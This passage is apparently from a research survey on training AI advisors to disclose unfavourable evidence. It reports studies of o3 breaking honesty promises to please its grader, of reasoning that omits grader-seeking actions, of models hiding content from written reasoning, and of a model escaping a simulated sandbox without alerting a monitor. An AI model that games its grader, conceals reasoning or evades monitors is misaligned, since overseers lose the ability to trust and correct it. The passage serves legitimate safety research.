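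Before each action, the agent writes down which answers it still considers possible. The main reward is based only on how the action compares with what a well-informed teacher would do, not on this list. Training with this reward raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points over the untrained models, across three models and three sets of tasks. Training with the same learning method but rewarding only right answers lowered accuracy by 1.0 point.

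The researchers tested a reward for the list itself on one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The three trained versions in the table used the same amount of data:

| Reward | Accuracy on new games of familiar types | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on simulated kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Actions | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Actions and stated beliefs | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
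| Stated beliefs | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

Rewarding stated beliefs did not teach the agent when to stop looking for evidence. However, across the three models, agents rewarded for both stated beliefs and actions wrote more accurate lists in five of six comparisons, although at least one pair of runs also differed in the amount of training data. An engineer who wants to know what her advisor believes might value more accurate lists over a higher score.

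After training with the main reward, the agents' choices were also more consistent with their own lists of possible answers. Before training, the agents picked one answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their list still named several. That range fell to 0.1% to 2.2% with training.

The main reward was for decisions, and the variant also rewarded beliefs. Neither rewarded the agent for revealing evidence, because the simulator already knew everything the agent had seen. The method therefore can't be used on real files that only the advisor has read. But a developer could train an advisor on artificial files and hope that the behaviour carries over. The gains in accuracy did carry over to the kitchen tasks, which the agents had never trained on and where no exact calculation was available.

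### Paying for confessions

OpenAI came closer to rewarding disclosure in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering a request, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. A judge model scored this confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the original answer. The model often admitted faults that it had hidden in its answer, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

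If admitting that it hadn't read a folder lowered the model's score for the report, the model would learn to hide the omission. Separating the two rewards removes this reason to stay silent, because the admission doesn't lower the report's score. Boutilier's deduction similarly cancels what the advisor would gain from a lie.

The confession is evidence about the model's own conduct. A model could confess that it skipped 3,000 pages and still not mention a failed weld on a page it did read. It also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. A developer could extend the method by asking the model to list everything in the files that counts against the report's conclusion, and scoring that list separately, but the judge would then have to know what the files contain.

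### Whether decisions match stated beliefs

An overseer can look for undisclosed information by comparing an advisor's probabilities with its decisions. Suppose an advisor gives each of 100 bridges a 0.7 chance of opening on time and recommends weekend shifts for 40 of them. Then 18 of those 40 open late (45%), compared with 12 of the other 60 (20%). The overall late rate of 30% fits the stated 0.7, but the recommendations contain information about the delays that the probabilities leave out.

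Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, applied this test to four medical tasks. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the diagnosis. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the models' decisions contained information about the patient's condition that their stated probabilities did not. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The models were still more inclined to diagnose a condition when they gave it a higher probability, except for Llama 4 Scout on the fever task.

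A gap like this doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything. If a model rounds both 0.66 and 0.74 to 0.7, its decisions will reflect some of the information that the rounding removed. And as Yamin and colleagues note, a sophisticated deceiver could pass the test by keeping its decisions consistent with its false probabilities.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated losses caused by wrong beliefs from losses caused by poor decisions. In the earlier example, approving the date either gains the engineer 3 or loses her 7. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6, so she should reject it. If the advisor reports 0.8 and recommends approval, the loss comes from its stated belief. If it reports 0.6 and still recommends approval, the loss comes from its decision. If it reports 0.8 but recommends rejection,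 its recommendation is better than the one its stated belief implies, which may mean that it used a different belief to decide.

Some mismatches are just poor decision-making. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the correct probability, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time with reasoning turned off, but did so reliably with reasoning on.

They then trained Qwen3-8B on artificial data, hail forecasts and clinical notes, and repeated the work with Llama3.1-8B. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but barely changed the probabilities, possibly because the model learned to go straight from the facts to the action. Training on a mixture of both kinds of task improved both. None of these rewards were for revealing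 evidence, but the results suggest that a model trained to disclose evidence might learn to write better rationales without using them to decide, or to decide better without explaining why.

### Learning to please the grader

Many of the theorems assume that an advisor cares only about its payment. Training can produce a model that comes close to this. The process that scores the model's output is called the grader, and such a model will exploit any difference between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants.

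*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested this on two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a training run that included no safety training. The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which a grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

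| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In other coding tests, the model also became more likely to follow the grader's preferences as training went on, while the influence of other people's preferences changed little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86. Released models may behave differently because they go through safety training that these versions of o3 did not.

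The late version was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. An advisor like this would show the failed weld as long as it expected a reward, and during training nobody could tell it from an advisor that wanted to inform the engineer. The two would behave differently once the engineer used the advisor on a real project with no reward for disclosure, or once the advisor worked out that nobody would check.

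The danger is greatest when a judge model decides the reward. If the judge scores alarming documents highly, training will favour reports that cite every failed inspection and leave out the repeat inspections that the welds passed. If the judge often misses omissions, as Fox and colleagues found, training will reward good presentation more reliably than completeness. Rewards based on a known outcome or a planted document are much harder to game. The developer should also keep some checks out of training, because a model can learn to satisfy any check that affects its reward.

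### Reading the model's reasoning instead

An overseer doesn't have to pay for a rationale if the reasoning that a model writes before it answers mentions the weld. But the tests in *Lie to Me* showed that models' reasoning often leaves out hints that influenced their answers. Højmark and colleagues found something similar in o3. It took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of their targeted tests, but its reasoning mentioned the grader in only 30% to 32%.

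Visible reasoning is also becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

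The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports AISI's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. An engineer needs only a few seconds to work out that a failed weld makes a delay more likely, so a model like this could probably do the same without writing anything down.

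AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words remained difficult. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

A record of the model's actions is not a complete substitute either. In 45% of the attempts it carried out, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can do, without alerting a monitor that was shown only its actions. The rate for earlier models was less than 15%. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64% of the runs.

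Reading the reasoning still takes little effort and sometimes reveals a lot, so an overseer should do it where she can. But she should be careful about rewarding what she finds there. If a model gets more reward whenever its reasoning mentions a document, the reasoning becomes another report written for a grader, and she can no longer use it as an independent check on the original report.

### A test of paid disclosure

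None of these experiments trained a model to disclose private evidence and then tested whether it would still do so at its own expense. No one appears to have published such a test, although researchers have already tried most of the parts separately. A developer could run it as follows:

1. Generate several thousand sets of artificial project files from known facts, so that software can calculate how far each document should move the forecast. Plant an important unfavourable document in most sets and none in the rest, to measure false disclosures.
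2. Confirm that the model understands each planted document when it reads that page alone.
3. Train one copy of the model with a Brier score for its forecasts. Train another with the same score plus a payment for each important document it cites and a penalty for each invented or irrelevant one.
4. Give both copies a stake in the decision by adding training tasks that pay them whenever a simulated engineer approves the opening date. Leave unfavourable documents out of these tasks, so that neither copy learns what to do when approval and disclosure conflict.
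5. Test both copies on new projects with unfamiliar kinds of bad news, where showing the planted document would lead the engineer to reject the date.
6. Run each test again without the planted document. If the forecast changes but the original report never mentioned the document, count it as withheld.

The main result would be the difference between the two copies' disclosure rates in step 5. To distinguish a rate of 60% from 70% with reasonable confidence, the developer would need about 360 test projects for each copy. She would also need to repeat the training several times, because Sin and colleagues' accuracy figures varied by up to four percentage points between similar runs.

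A third copy, trained only for accuracy but instructed to disclose unfavourable evidence, would show whether rewarding disclosure is worth the extra effort. Li, Oh and colleagues found that a simple instruction already helped customer service agents.

The developer could also use Højmark and colleagues' method and train some copies of the finished advisor on documents about a grader that rewards disclosure, and others on documents about a grader that rewards approval. If the copies trained on the approval documents stopped mentioning failed welds, the original training had mostly taught the advisor what its grader rewarded. If both groups kept mentioning them, an engineer would have some reason to trust the advisor on a project where nobody rewards disclosure.
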